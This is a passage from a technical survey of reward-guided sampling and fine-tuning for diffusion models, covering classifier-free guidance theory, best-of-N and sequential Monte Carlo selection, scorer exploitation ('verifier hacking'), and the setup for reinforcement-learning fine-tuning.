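The leading $A$ puts the result in the subspace, and for the perpendicular $g$ above, $A^\top g=0$, so the push is zero. Backpropagating through the diffusion model therefore removes the part of the scorer's gradient that is perpendicular to the subspace of real images.

They tested this with 64-dimensional data in a 16-dimensional subspace and a learned score network. The naive variant used the same clean estimate but skipped the backpropagation through the diffusion model, and its samples ended up much further from the subspace. Javid and colleagues' published algorithm also skips this step. It takes the classifier's gradient with respect to $\hat x_0$ and adds it directly to the sample. Their FIDs are good, so skipping the backpropagation can't do severe damage with a classifier on ImageNet. It is an open question how far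 the linear result applies to photographs.

Staying in the subspace still leaves room to travel far from ordinary images within it. Guo and colleagues analyse this with guided sampling in rounds: each round generates a batch, takes the reward's gradient at the batch average, and uses it to guide the next round. They assume a concave reward whose curvature is at most $L$, and a score network that is linear in $x_t$, which makes the pretrained model a Gaussian with the data's mean $\bar\mu$ and covariance $\bar\Sigma$. The average output then converges to the point in the subspace that maximises

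$$r(x)-\frac\lambda2\,(x-\bar\mu)^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar\mu), \qquad \lambda>L .$$

The penalty grows fastest in the directions where the data vary least. It equals $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the Gaussian prior and a copy of it with the mean moved to $x$, so $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. The penalty comes from the pretrained score function and isn't added by hand. Because the theorem requires $\lambda$ to exceed $L$, it doesn't guarantee that guidance alone reaches the highest possible reward.

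Guo and colleagues treat that as a limitation and remove it by also fine-tuning the score network on its own guided output. The average then approaches the maximum reward within the subspace, with a gap that shrinks roughly as one over the number of rounds. In the simulation, guidance alone stopped short of the maximum and its samples mostly stayed near the training data, while the fine-tuned version reached the maximum but moved away from the data. This is an improvement only if the reward is the true goal, because the penalty that fine-tuning removes also protects against exploiting a flawed reward.

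A test with Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that guidance alone can also change images a lot. Guo and colleagues took the reward from an ImageNet network whose last layer they had replaced with random weights, so a high reward had no meaning to a person. The reward rose over the rounds and then levelled off, at a higher value when the target $y$ was higher. Over the same rounds, the example images changed from photographs with detailed backgrounds to increasingly abstract, stylised pictures.

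## What does classifier-free guidance do to the samples?

Classifier guidance needs a second network that can classify noisy images. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced a way to get the same kind of steering from the diffusion model alone, and almost all text-to-image models now use this method. Even without an outside scorer, strong guidance moves samples far from the prior.

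### Two predictions from one network

Training replaces the prompt or class label, $c$, with an empty marker, $\varnothing$, in a random 10–20% of examples. One network therefore learns to predict the noise in an image both with and without $c$. Ho and Salimans found that dropping 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and dropping half was worse.

At each sampling step the network runs twice on the same noisy image, giving $\epsilon_c$ with the prompt and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ without it. The sampler then takes an ordinary step with

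$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \gamma\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

At $\gamma=1$ this is the plain conditional model, and a larger $\gamma$ extrapolates beyond it. If the two predictions for some pixel are 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, $\gamma=7$ gives 1.2. (Some papers call $\gamma-1$ the guidance weight. All the scales below use $\gamma$.)

Noise predictions are rescaled score functions, so the same combination applies to the score functions. By Bayes' rule,

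$$\gamma\nabla\log p_t(x_t\mid c)+(1-\gamma)\nabla\log p_t(x_t) = \nabla\log p_t(x_t)+\gamma\nabla\log p_t(c\mid x_t).$$

This is classifier guidance at scale $\gamma$, with a classifier that exists only implicitly, in the difference between the two predictions. The apparent target is

$$p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^\gamma \;\propto\; p(x\mid c)^\gamma\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}.$$

If the prior is the conditional model $p(x\mid c)$, the target is a tilted distribution with reward $\log p(c\mid x)$ and $\beta=1/(\gamma-1)$.

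With learned predictions, the identity is only approximate. A network's outputs need not be gradients, so there may be no classifier whose gradient equals the difference. Ho and Salimans regarded this as an advantage. FID and the other common measure, Inception Score, both depend on an image-recognition network, and classifier guidance might have improved them simply by fooling such networks. That explanation is much less plausible for a method that never follows a classifier's gradient.

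### One measure rises while the other worsens

The Inception Score is high if the recognition network assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. Unlike FID, it doesn't penalise a model for making nearly the same picture every time within a class. Ho and Salimans measured both on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, using 50,000 images per setting and 256 sampling steps:

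| $\gamma$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID and Inception Score both improve up to about $\gamma=1.3$. Beyond that, the Inception Score keeps rising but FID worsens, and by $\gamma=2$ FID is worse than with no guidance. At 64 by 64 pixels, FID starts to worsen earlier, at $\gamma=1.1$.

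The best FID with classifier-free guidance was lower than the 2.97 of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model, but each step runs the diffusion network twice. With half as many steps, which makes the compute comparable, the best FID was 3.02. These results are from 2022, and later models have far lower FIDs, but the trade-off has persisted.

Small guidance scales improve FID, even though guidance could only worsen the FID of a perfect conditional model, which would already match the real images of each class. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) suggest that guidance partly compensates for errors in the learned score function. In their small example, the network is most accurate near the main cluster of the data, and guidance concentrates samples there. They expect that some of the benefit also comes from making pictures cleaner than typical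 training images.

### Why the samples miss the apparent target

At each noise level, the guided score is the exact score of $p_t(x\mid c)^\gamma p_t(x)^{1-\gamma}$. But sampling with it does not exactly produce the distribution given by the same formula for clean images, because raising densities to a power and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first. The same is true of a scaled classifier gradient. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) still describes the clean-image formula as approximately what guidance samples from.

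Bradley and Nakkiran analyze an example where each sample is a single number. The distribution is $N(0,2)$ without a prompt and $N(0,1)$ with one. Raising the first density to the power $1-\gamma$ and the second to the power $\gamma$, then multiplying and normalizing, gives a target of $N(0,\,2/(\gamma+1))$.

In the noise schedule used so far, the conditional score function is $-x_t$ at every level and the unconditional one is $-x_t/(1+e^{-2t})$. Each small deterministic step therefore multiplies the number by

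$$1-h(\gamma-1)\frac{e^{-2t}}{1+e^{-2t}} .$$

Over a whole run, these factors multiply to $2^{-(\gamma-1)/2}$, so the final variance is $2^{1-\gamma}$. The random sampler can also be solved exactly, and its final variance is $(2-2^{2-2\gamma})/(2\gamma-1)$.

| $\gamma$ | Variance of the target | Random sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
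| 7 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.016 |

The two samplers agree without guidance. With guidance they differ, and both produce less varied samples than the target. At $\gamma=7$, the KL divergence from the conditional prior is 0.32 nats for the target, 0.51 for the random sampler and 1.59 for the deterministic one. These figures are for one-dimensional samples, and they would be a thousand times as large for an image with a thousand independent dimensions of this kind.

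Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the missing factor for the deterministic sampler in general. In the present notation, the density of the final samples is proportional to

$$p(x\mid c)^\gamma\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}\,\exp\left(-\gamma(\gamma-1)\int_0^\infty \big\lVert\nabla\log p_t(c\mid X_t)\big\rVert^2\,dt\right),$$

where $X_t$ is the path that ends at $x$. (They stop just short of zero noise to avoid infinities.) An image loses probability if the conditional and unconditional predictions disagreed strongly on the way to it. In the Gaussian example at $\gamma=3$, the target is proportional to $e^{-x^2}$ and the extra factor is another $e^{-x^2}$, which halves the variance from 0.50 to 0.25.

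The mismatch also occurs in masked diffusion models, which start from hidden tokens instead of Gaussian noise and reveal them one by one. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) proves that guidance samples exactly from the tilted target when there is one token to reveal, but in general does not when there are two.

### The predictor-corrector reading

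Bradley and Nakkiran also give a positive account of the random sampler. Write $s_\gamma$ for the guided score function at scale $\gamma$, so that $s_1$ is the plain conditional one. A guided random step adds $h[x_t+2s_\gamma]$ and noise. Since $2s_\gamma=s_1+s_{2\gamma-1}$, the step splits into

$$x_{t-h} = x_t + \underbrace{h\,[x_t+s_1]}_{\text{predictor}} + \underbrace{h\,s_{2\gamma-1}+\sqrt{2h}\;z}_{\text{corrector}} .$$

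The predictor is a deterministic step of the unguided conditional model. The corrector is a step of Langevin dynamics, which moves a sample toward higher log density and adds noise. Repeating the corrector many times at a fixed noise level would produce samples from $p_t(x\mid c)^{2\gamma-1}p_t(x)^{2-2\gamma}$.

Guidance at scale 7 thus alternates between plain denoising and corrector steps that move samples towards a distribution with exponent 13. One corrector step per noise level is too few to reach that distribution, but in the Gaussian example the sampler comes close, with a variance of 0.154 at $\gamma=7$ compared with 0.143 for the corrector's distribution.

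On Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, explicit predictor-corrector sampling produced images that looked about as strongly guided as the theory predicts. Adding corrector steps tended to improve image quality, sometimes even at $\gamma=1$. The equivalence doesn't cover the deterministic sampler, which is more common in practice.

### To the edge of the data, and past it

Samples can miss the target by much more than a wrong variance. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) considers two equally common classes on separate intervals, one to the left of zero and one to the right. Every number in the right-hand interval belongs to the right-hand class $c$, so $p(c\mid x)=1$ there. Raising 1 to a power changes nothing, so the tilted target is the ordinary class distribution at every $\gamma\ge1$.

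Guided samples nevertheless collect at the outer edge of the interval. For the deterministic sampler with exact score functions, the probability of ending near the edge provably approaches 1 exponentially fast as $\gamma$ grows, while the region that counts as "near" slowly shrinks. This happens because the classes overlap at high noise levels, which gives the implicit classifier a slope pointing away from the other class. Guidance amplifies that slope and pushes the sample past the edge. As the noise fades, the conditional model pulls the sample back to just inside the edge.

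Two Gaussian classes centred on $-1$ and $1$, with unit variance, have unbounded support. When the guidance strength $\gamma$ is large, the sample exceeds $\sqrt{\gamma-1}$ with high probability. The peak of the tilted target also moves outward, but its position grows only like $\tfrac12\log\gamma$.

A sample pushed outside the data's range can return only if the learned score function is accurate there, and training provides few examples from that region. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any bound on the average squared error, however small, there are data distributions and learned score functions within that bound for which strong enough guidance leaves almost every sample outside the data's range. The errors are in the tails of the distribution, where they barely affect the training loss. The proof uses a constructed worst case, so it doesn't establish the guidance scale at which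 a real image model fails, but it does explain how a model can be accurate on ordinary noisy images and still produce corrupted pictures under strong guidance.

### When variety collapses

Much of the loss of variety happens early in sampling, while the image is still mostly noise. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) shows this using exact denoisers on a one-dimensional distribution that has two peaks given the prompt. Guidance at $\gamma=6$ at every noise level almost eliminated one peak. Switching guidance off at high noise levels restored that peak, whereas switching it off at low noise levels made little difference. The paper also reports that early guidance in real models drives samples towards a handful of "template images" per prompt.

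Jiang and Ma tested ten points on a circle, four of which the prompt makes twice as likely as the rest. The tilted target makes those four equally likely. With constant guidance at $\gamma=3$, the rarest of the four appeared 67% as often as the most common, and at $\gamma=9$ only 10% as often. The two that nearly disappeared are at the ends of the group, next to less likely points. The measured frequencies were within about 2% of the path formula's predictions in total variation distance.

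Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, ask where the samples collapse to. Their model treats the images for a prompt as several Gaussian clusters and the unconditional images as one broad Gaussian, on the grounds that unconditional models are much cruder in practice. Guidance then has two effects:

- It multiplies each cluster's offset from the overall mean by $\gamma$, which exaggerates the features typical of that cluster.
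- It reweights the result by $\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}\lVert z\rVert^2\right)$, where $z$ is the starting noise that leads to an image (suitably scaled). This favours images close to the one that the sampler would make from zero noise.

The coefficient $\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}$ never exceeds one half, and they derive a limit on how tightly the reweighting can concentrate samples. The Gaussian example has no such limit, since its variance shrinks towards zero. The results differ because the Gaussian example assumes that the prompt narrows the distribution, while this analysis assumes that each cluster is as wide as the unconditional Gaussian.

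Pfrommer and colleagues checked the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, using prompts whose unguided pictures split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at each guidance scale $\gamma$. The version that appears in the near-zero-noise image became more common as $\gamma$ rose, but the other still appeared at high scales. Partial collapse therefore describes real models better than total collapse does, at least for coarse features like these.

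### Oversaturation and three remedies

Strong guidance also produces garish colours. *Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao et al., 2025) traces this to the vector length of the latent, the compressed array that models such as Stable Diffusion generate and then decode into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, this length and the colour saturation both grew with the guidance scale. The paper proves that, for a mixture of Gaussians, guidance moves samples from an outlying class further outward than sampling without guidance from the same noise. Its fix rotates the estimate of the clean latent away from the unconditional estimate instead of extrapolating along a straight line, so the estimate's length can grow by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$ at each step.

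A simpler remedy is to apply guidance only at middle noise levels. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered the best FID of EDM2-XXL, a large ImageNet model, from 1.81 to 1.40 at 512 by 512 pixels by using guidance in only 6 of 32 steps and raising its scale from 1.2 to 2.0. FID also fell from 2.23 to 1.68 for a smaller version of the model, and from 3.04 to 2.40 for DiT-XL/2, which has a different architecture. They chose the interval and scale that gave the best FID, which makes these numbers look somewhat better than they should. But a distance based on DINOv2 features also improved, from 33.09 to 29.16 with settings chosen for that metric, mostly through better recall. On Stable Diffusion XL, limiting the interval also reduced oversaturation while keeping the images crisp.

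The second remedy, autoguidance, replaces the unconditional prediction with that of a weaker version of the same model. Guidance then pushes samples away from the weaker model's mistakes, and pushes them less strongly away from other prompts. Pfrommer and colleagues regard classifier-free guidance as related to autoguidance, because an unconditional model is also cruder than a conditional one. If they are right, better unconditional models could make classifier-free guidance less useful.

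Jiang and Ma instead vary the guidance scale smoothly. In the standard schedule, the noise rate rises from 0.1 to 20, so a constant scale gives the noisiest moments about 200 times as much weight in their path integral as the cleanest. Their schedule divides the scale by this rate and reduces guidance further at both ends. They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1,000 prompts and only 8 sampling steps. The last column is the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct images among 16 for one prompt.

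| Schedule | Nominal $\gamma$ | Saturation | ImageReward | FID | Distinct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 0.21 | −0.50 | 74.4 | 6.5 |
| Constant | 11 | 0.32 | −0.03 | 68.7 | 5.2 |
| Constant | 23 | 0.47 | −0.33 | 82.3 | 5.7 |
| Interval | 3 | 0.22 | −0.46 | 72.5 | 6.5 |
| Interval | 11 | 0.34 | −0.31 | 76.8 | 6.0 |
| Interval | 23 | 0.46 | −0.99 | 110.9 | 6.8 |
| Designed | 3 | 0.21 | −0.52 | 77.3 | 6.8 |
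| Designed | 11 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 68.8 | 5.3 |
| Designed | 23 | 0.33 | +0.03 | 74.5 | 5.2 |

Real photographs have a saturation of 0.33 on this measure. The designed schedule prevents damage at extreme scales, but a sensible constant scale is nearly as good. The rise in distinct images at $\gamma=23$ under constant guidance isn't an improvement, since Jiang and Ma attribute such increases to distortions that scatter the images in feature space.

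Interval guidance does badly here except at the lowest scale. The ImageNet results seem to contradict this, but they come from a different test. Jiang and Ma fixed the interval in advance and raised the scale inside it to keep the total amount of guidance equal, so a nominal scale of 11 became almost 18. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tuned the interval and used much lower scales.

### How this differs from optimising an outside scorer

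An outside scorer can respond to a few features and ignore the rest of the picture, just as a classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label right. According to *Generative Models* (2026), classifier-free guidance produces better pictures because it relies on a conditional density, which, unlike a classifier, has to account for the whole image. Its implicit classifier should therefore be harder to exploit with a small, meaningless change to the pixels.

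The implicit classifier in classifier-free guidance is, up to a constant, a ratio of two densities, $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$. An image can score well because it fits the prompt, or because it is unlikely with the prompt but even less likely without it. Far from the data, both densities are tiny and the network has learned neither well, so the ratio is no more trustworthy there than a scorer's output.

When the label is easy to recognise, the tilted target stays fairly close to the conditional prior. Suppose the implicit classifier gives every image of a class a probability of at least 0.9 of belonging to that class. The KL divergence of the target from the conditional prior is then at most $(\gamma-1)\log(1/0.9)$, or 0.63 nats at $\gamma=7$. In the example with two separate intervals, it is exactly zero. The samples still end up at the edge, because the sampler doesn't draw from the target. A bound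 on how far a tilted distribution lies from the prior therefore doesn't guarantee that samples stay close to the prior if the method only approximates that distribution.

Under constant guidance, the ImageReward score rises up to $\gamma=11$ and then falls. Nobody optimised ImageReward in that experiment, so it works as a held-out scorer. Strong guidance can therefore spoil pictures in much the same way as optimising a flawed reward. If a fine-tuning method later uses a guided model as its anchor, that anchor is already some distance from the prior.

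## How can samples be selected by reward without retraining?

Selection can use the reward without changing the denoising steps, whereas guidance alters every step to raise the reward. The model generates several images, or several partly denoised ones, and the scorer's ratings determine which are kept. Selection needs no gradient, so it also works with rules such as a text-recognition check.

### Best-of-N

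The simplest version draws $N$ images from the prior and returns the one with the highest reward. To see how far this moves the distribution, let $F(x)$ be the fraction of prior images whose reward is below $r(x)$. An image wins if it is one of the $N$ draws and the other $N-1$ all have lower rewards, so its density is

$$p_N(x) = N\,F(x)^{N-1}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

If the reward is continuous, $u=F(x)$ is uniform between 0 and 1 under the prior and has density $Nu^{N-1}$ among the winners. The KL divergence is therefore

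$$\log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log u\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

because the integral equals $-1/N$. The result depends only on $N$. The table combines it with the earlier Gaussian example, where the prior is $N(0,1)$, the reward is $x$ and true quality is $x-x^2/4$.

| $N$ | KL (nats) | Average reward | Tilted distribution's reward at the same KL | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
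| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 0.12 |

Best-of-N gains almost as much reward per nat as the tilted distribution, which is the best possible. It is also slow, since doubling $N$ adds less than 0.7 nats. But true quality peaks at about 0.94 near $N=30$ and then falls, so plain selection from the prior can overoptimise too. (In this example it is still better than the prior's average of $-0.25$, even with 10,000 draws.)

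The density formula also implies that $p_N$ is at most $N$ times $p_{\text{ref}}$. Quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction of draws, has a similar limit. Suppose one in 10,000 images from the prior has a flaw that causes the scorer to give it the maximum score. Best-of-100 returns such an image about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time.

With tied rewards, the KL formula is only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example with two equally likely outputs. The exact divergence is $\log 2 - h(2^{-N})$, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. It never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

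Ties are common in practice. In *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model scored images from 1 to 10. Several candidates shared the top score for over 80% of prompts, and at least 20 shared it for roughly 30% of prompts. Choosing among tied candidates would be random, so *Flash-BoN* adds head-to-head comparisons between the best ones.

The divergence in the opposite direction, from the prior to the selected distribution, shows the loss of variety more clearly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds it by $N-1-\log N$. At $N=100$ this is 94 nats, compared with 3.6 in the other direction, because best-of-100 almost never returns an image of median reward or below.

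### Selecting during generation

Best-of-N finishes every image, including those that are clearly going wrong halfway. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects along the way. It needs a random sampler, so that copies of the same noisy image can develop differently:

1. Draw $k$ samples of pure noise. These are the particles.
2. Advance each particle by one denoising step.
3. Estimate each particle's soft value, usually as the reward of the one-step clean estimate. Call the estimate $\hat V_t(x_t)$, with $\hat V=0$ for pure noise and $\hat V_0=r$ for the finished image.
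4. Give each particle the weight $\exp\big((\hat V_{t-1}(x_{t-1})-\hat V_t(x_t))/\beta\big)$.
5. Draw $k$ particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Return to step 2 until the images are clean.

Suppose four particles begin a step with equal estimates and end it with estimates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, each of the four draws has a 56% chance of picking the first particle, a 21% chance for each of the middle two, and a 3% chance for the last. The first particle gets 2.2 copies on average, and the last usually disappears.

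With enough particles, errors in the estimates don't bias the result. Multiplying the weights along a path cancels the intermediate estimates and leaves $\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)$, the factor in the tilted distribution. In *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) prove for their version that, under regularity conditions, averages over the particles converge to those of the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. Better estimates reduce the number of particles needed, but they don't correct errors in the scorer, because those errors are part of the tilted distribution.

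With few particles, one bad early estimate can eliminate the only particle that would have become a good image. Resampling also reduces variety by chance. Even if four particles have equal weights, each has a 32% chance of getting no copy, and after enough rounds all the remaining particles descend from one early particle. Kim and colleagues note that traditional SMC typically needs thousands of particles, far too many for an image model. *VASR* (2026) reports that diversity collapses in existing SMC methods. Its method preserved more separate lineages on two small image datasets and on Stable Diffusion by controlling the variance that reward-guided resampling introduces.

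Another approach, from *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026), is to repeatedly add noise to samples and denoise them again. If the two kinds of step are correctly matched, the distribution of clean images converges to the exact tilted distribution even when the intermediate estimates are inaccurate. In the paper's image experiments, the reward kept rising with more computation after the rewards from methods that only denoise had levelled off.

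### Four samplers

Wu and colleagues introduced the Twisted Diffusion Sampler in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023). It advances the particles with gradient guidance, so fewer of them are wasted. To stay exact in the limit, each weight gets an extra factor

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)},$$

where $m$ is the probability density of the guided step. A particle that guidance has pushed somewhere the prior would rarely go loses weight accordingly.

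Feynman-Kac steering does not need gradients. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) allow any weights whose product along a path equals $\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)$, and any way of advancing the particles. They used ImageReward to steer Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has 0.8 billion parameters. With three particles, the steered model beat a fine-tuned version of the 2.6-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion XL on GenEval, and took less time and computation per image. GenEval's rule-based check is a useful held-out test here, although it doesn't measure how good the images look.

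The same researchers used eight particles to make a text diffusion model produce toxic language, which could help test safety filters. The toxicity rate rose from 0.3% to 64.7%, whereas the cap above limits best-of-8 to 2.4%. Selection during generation compounds from step to step, so it can favor high-reward samples far more strongly than best-of-N with the same number of samples.

The compounding is easy to calculate for soft value-based decoding, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Singhal and colleagues describe it, the sampler draws $k$ candidates at each step and continues from the one with the highest estimated reward, so each step is a best-of-$k$ selection. With $k=4$ and no ties, each step moves 0.64 nats from the prior's step, which adds up to 32 nats over 50 steps. This total is for the whole path and is an upper bound for the finished image, since different paths can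 lead to the same image. Best-of-4 on finished images uses about as many network runs but moves only 0.64 nats in total. Singhal and colleagues point out that soft value-based decoding targets the limit of an infinitely strong tilt, and that always keeping a single candidate reduces variety.

Kim and colleagues' sampler also uses guided steps and corrective weights, but it introduces the reward gradually, multiplying it by a factor $\lambda_t$ that rises from 0 in pure noise to 1 in the finished image. Early estimates of the clean image are unreliable, and this tempering keeps them from eliminating particles too soon. It also weakens guidance at the noise levels where the gradient is most likely to push samples away from realistic images.

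The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the aesthetic predictor or PickScore as the reward. The method achieved rewards similar to or higher than those of fine-tuned models, with more varied images and higher scores on the held-out metrics, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Guidance without particles preserved variety but barely raised the reward.

A harder test allowed only 1,024 queries to the aesthetic predictor, and the search used a surrogate scorer fitted to the predictor's outputs. A fine-tuning method had an aesthetic score of 6.88 but an ImageReward of $-0.31$. The tempered sampler had an aesthetic score of 6.77 and an ImageReward of 1.25.

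Tempering was essential to these results. When Kim and colleagues switched it off, the sampler overoptimised the aesthetic score and got a low ImageReward, even with 32 particles. With tempering, both scores were high with only four or eight particles. Both versions target the same tilted distribution, so the hacking must have come from how badly a few particles approximated it.

### What happens when search exploits its scorer

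Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, ran best-of-N on an ImageNet model, using an image classifier as the scorer. More candidates raised the Inception Score, as expected when selecting the most recognisable image of each class. But the classifier scores each image separately, so variety doesn't raise the score. As the search grew, the selected images became more alike, which worsened FID. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking" (a verifier is a scorer used for search).

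They also tried two local searches. One looks for better starting noise near the current best, and the other partly re-noises promising samples and keeps the best continuations. Both reduced the FID problem while still raising the Inception Score. These searches explored less of the space of possible images, so they converged more slowly on the classifier's bias.

The damage was milder on FLUX.1-dev, a much larger text-to-image model. The table shows averages over the 200 prompts of DrawBench, a general-purpose test set. The search budget allows 96 candidates per prompt, or 3.6 nats by the formula. The last column is a score out of 100 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images and was not used in the selection.

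| Scorer used for selection | Aesthetic | CLIP similarity | ImageReward | Gemini's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP similarity | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting images for aesthetic quality made them match their prompts slightly less well, and selecting for CLIP similarity made them slightly less attractive. Gemini's scores rose in every case, and most with the combined ranking. On a stricter test of prompt matching with 64 candidates, aesthetic selection did more harm, lowering scores in five of six categories. The texture score, for example, fell from 0.629 to 0.583.

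Ma and colleagues attribute the mildness to search leaving the learned score function unchanged, so the model could have produced each selected image without search. This explanation is fair for best-of-N at this scale. It is less reassuring for selection at every step, which can choose even a path that is extremely rare under the prior.

Rawal and colleagues repeated this kind of cross-check in 2026 with newer scorers. On Wan 2.1, selecting and evaluating with the same scorer gave a 270% improvement for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore, which measures prompt-matching. They suspect that ImageReward is especially easy to overoptimise, because its scores jumped with a small pool of candidates and then stayed flat. The percentages are poor evidence for this, since ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary and a baseline near zero inflates any gain. Their example images are better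 evidence, because when the same model selected and evaluated, it sometimes gave the full score to pictures that plainly didn't match the prompt. Selecting with general-purpose vision-language models never produced the largest gain on any measure, but it improved all of them, by 6–14%.

*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that images found by search could be adversarial examples for the scorers, and suggests training more robust scorers on them. Optimising the initial noise by gradient can exploit a scorer even more severely. In *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), one such method, optimising for PickScore, adds unnatural noise patterns to fine textures over 30 steps.

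### Is it worth checking half-finished images?

Studies usually measure how much compute search uses by counting runs of the diffusion network, which leaves out the scorer. Rawal and colleagues instead gave each method 300 seconds per prompt on the same type of processor and averaged its results over that time. On GenAI-Bench, a test of prompt-matching, best-of-N averaged 0.60 to 0.65 across three models. Breadth-first search, which scores partial images and discards the worst, averaged 0.43 to 0.50 because the repeated scoring left time for far fewer candidates. When they counted only network runs, breadth-first search had looked marginally better than best-of-N.

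The paper's own method reduces the computation best-of-N needs. It generates rough drafts by skipping layers, reusing earlier computations and stopping early, then finishes only the highest-scoring draft at full quality. This raised the average to between 0.66 and 0.68. The comparison didn't include Feynman-Kac steering or Kim and colleagues' sampler, so it doesn't show whether resampling particles is worth the computation.

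A scorer that needs less compute can also help. The method in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) skips part of the generation pipeline and avoids decoding each candidate into pixels and re-encoding it for the scorer. Given the same amount of time, its GenEval results were 3.1% better than a CLIP-based scorer's for best-of-2, but only 0.5% better for best-of-6.

### Selection compared with fine-tuning

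Fine-tuning does its optimisation once, during training, while selection repeats it for every image. But *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that a fine-tuned model needs compute-intensive retraining when the reward changes, and a search doesn't. A user who finds a blind spot in a scorer can replace the scorer before generating the next image.

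Selection can return only images that the sampler generates. If a model gets a difficult prompt right once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-100 will contain a correct image less than 10% of the time, however good the scorer is. Stepwise selection helps only if the reward estimates are accurate enough early on to identify promising images. Fine-tuning can make a rare correct image common, but the same mechanism can also amplify rare images that the scorer overrates.

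Best-of-N can also be combined with fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues applied it to a version of Stable Diffusion XL fine-tuned on human preferences. Fine-tuning had raised the model's average PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and adding best-of-N raised it to 23.54. Because PickScore was one of the three scorers used for selection, this increase shows more optimisation, but not necessarily better pictures.

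*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) searches for varied, high-reward images during training and then fine-tunes the model to generate them. The model no longer needs the search at generation time, but if the search exploited flaws in the scorer, the model can learn to exploit them too.

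## How does reinforcement learning fine-tune a diffusion model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) seeks higher reward by updating the model's weights instead of steering sampling. The model generates images, a scorer or a rule rates them, and an update makes the choices that led to the better images more likely. The standard update needs the probability of each finished image, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model because it requires summing over every noisy path that ends at that image. The methods of 2023 avoided this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Some newer methods train only on the finished images.

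### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

An RL problem has states, actions and rewards, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, fit denoising into this scheme:

- The state is the prompt $c$, the noise level $t$ and the noisy image $x_t$.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$.
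- The policy is the model's denoising step, $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights.
- The reward is $r(x_0,c)$ at the last step and zero before it.

A run starts from pure noise $x_T$ and ends after $T$ steps. With a random sampler, each step draws from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t,c)$ and a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, so

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}.$$

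The distribution of finished images may be arbitrarily complicated, but one run of the network gives the exact log-probability of a step.

### The policy gradient

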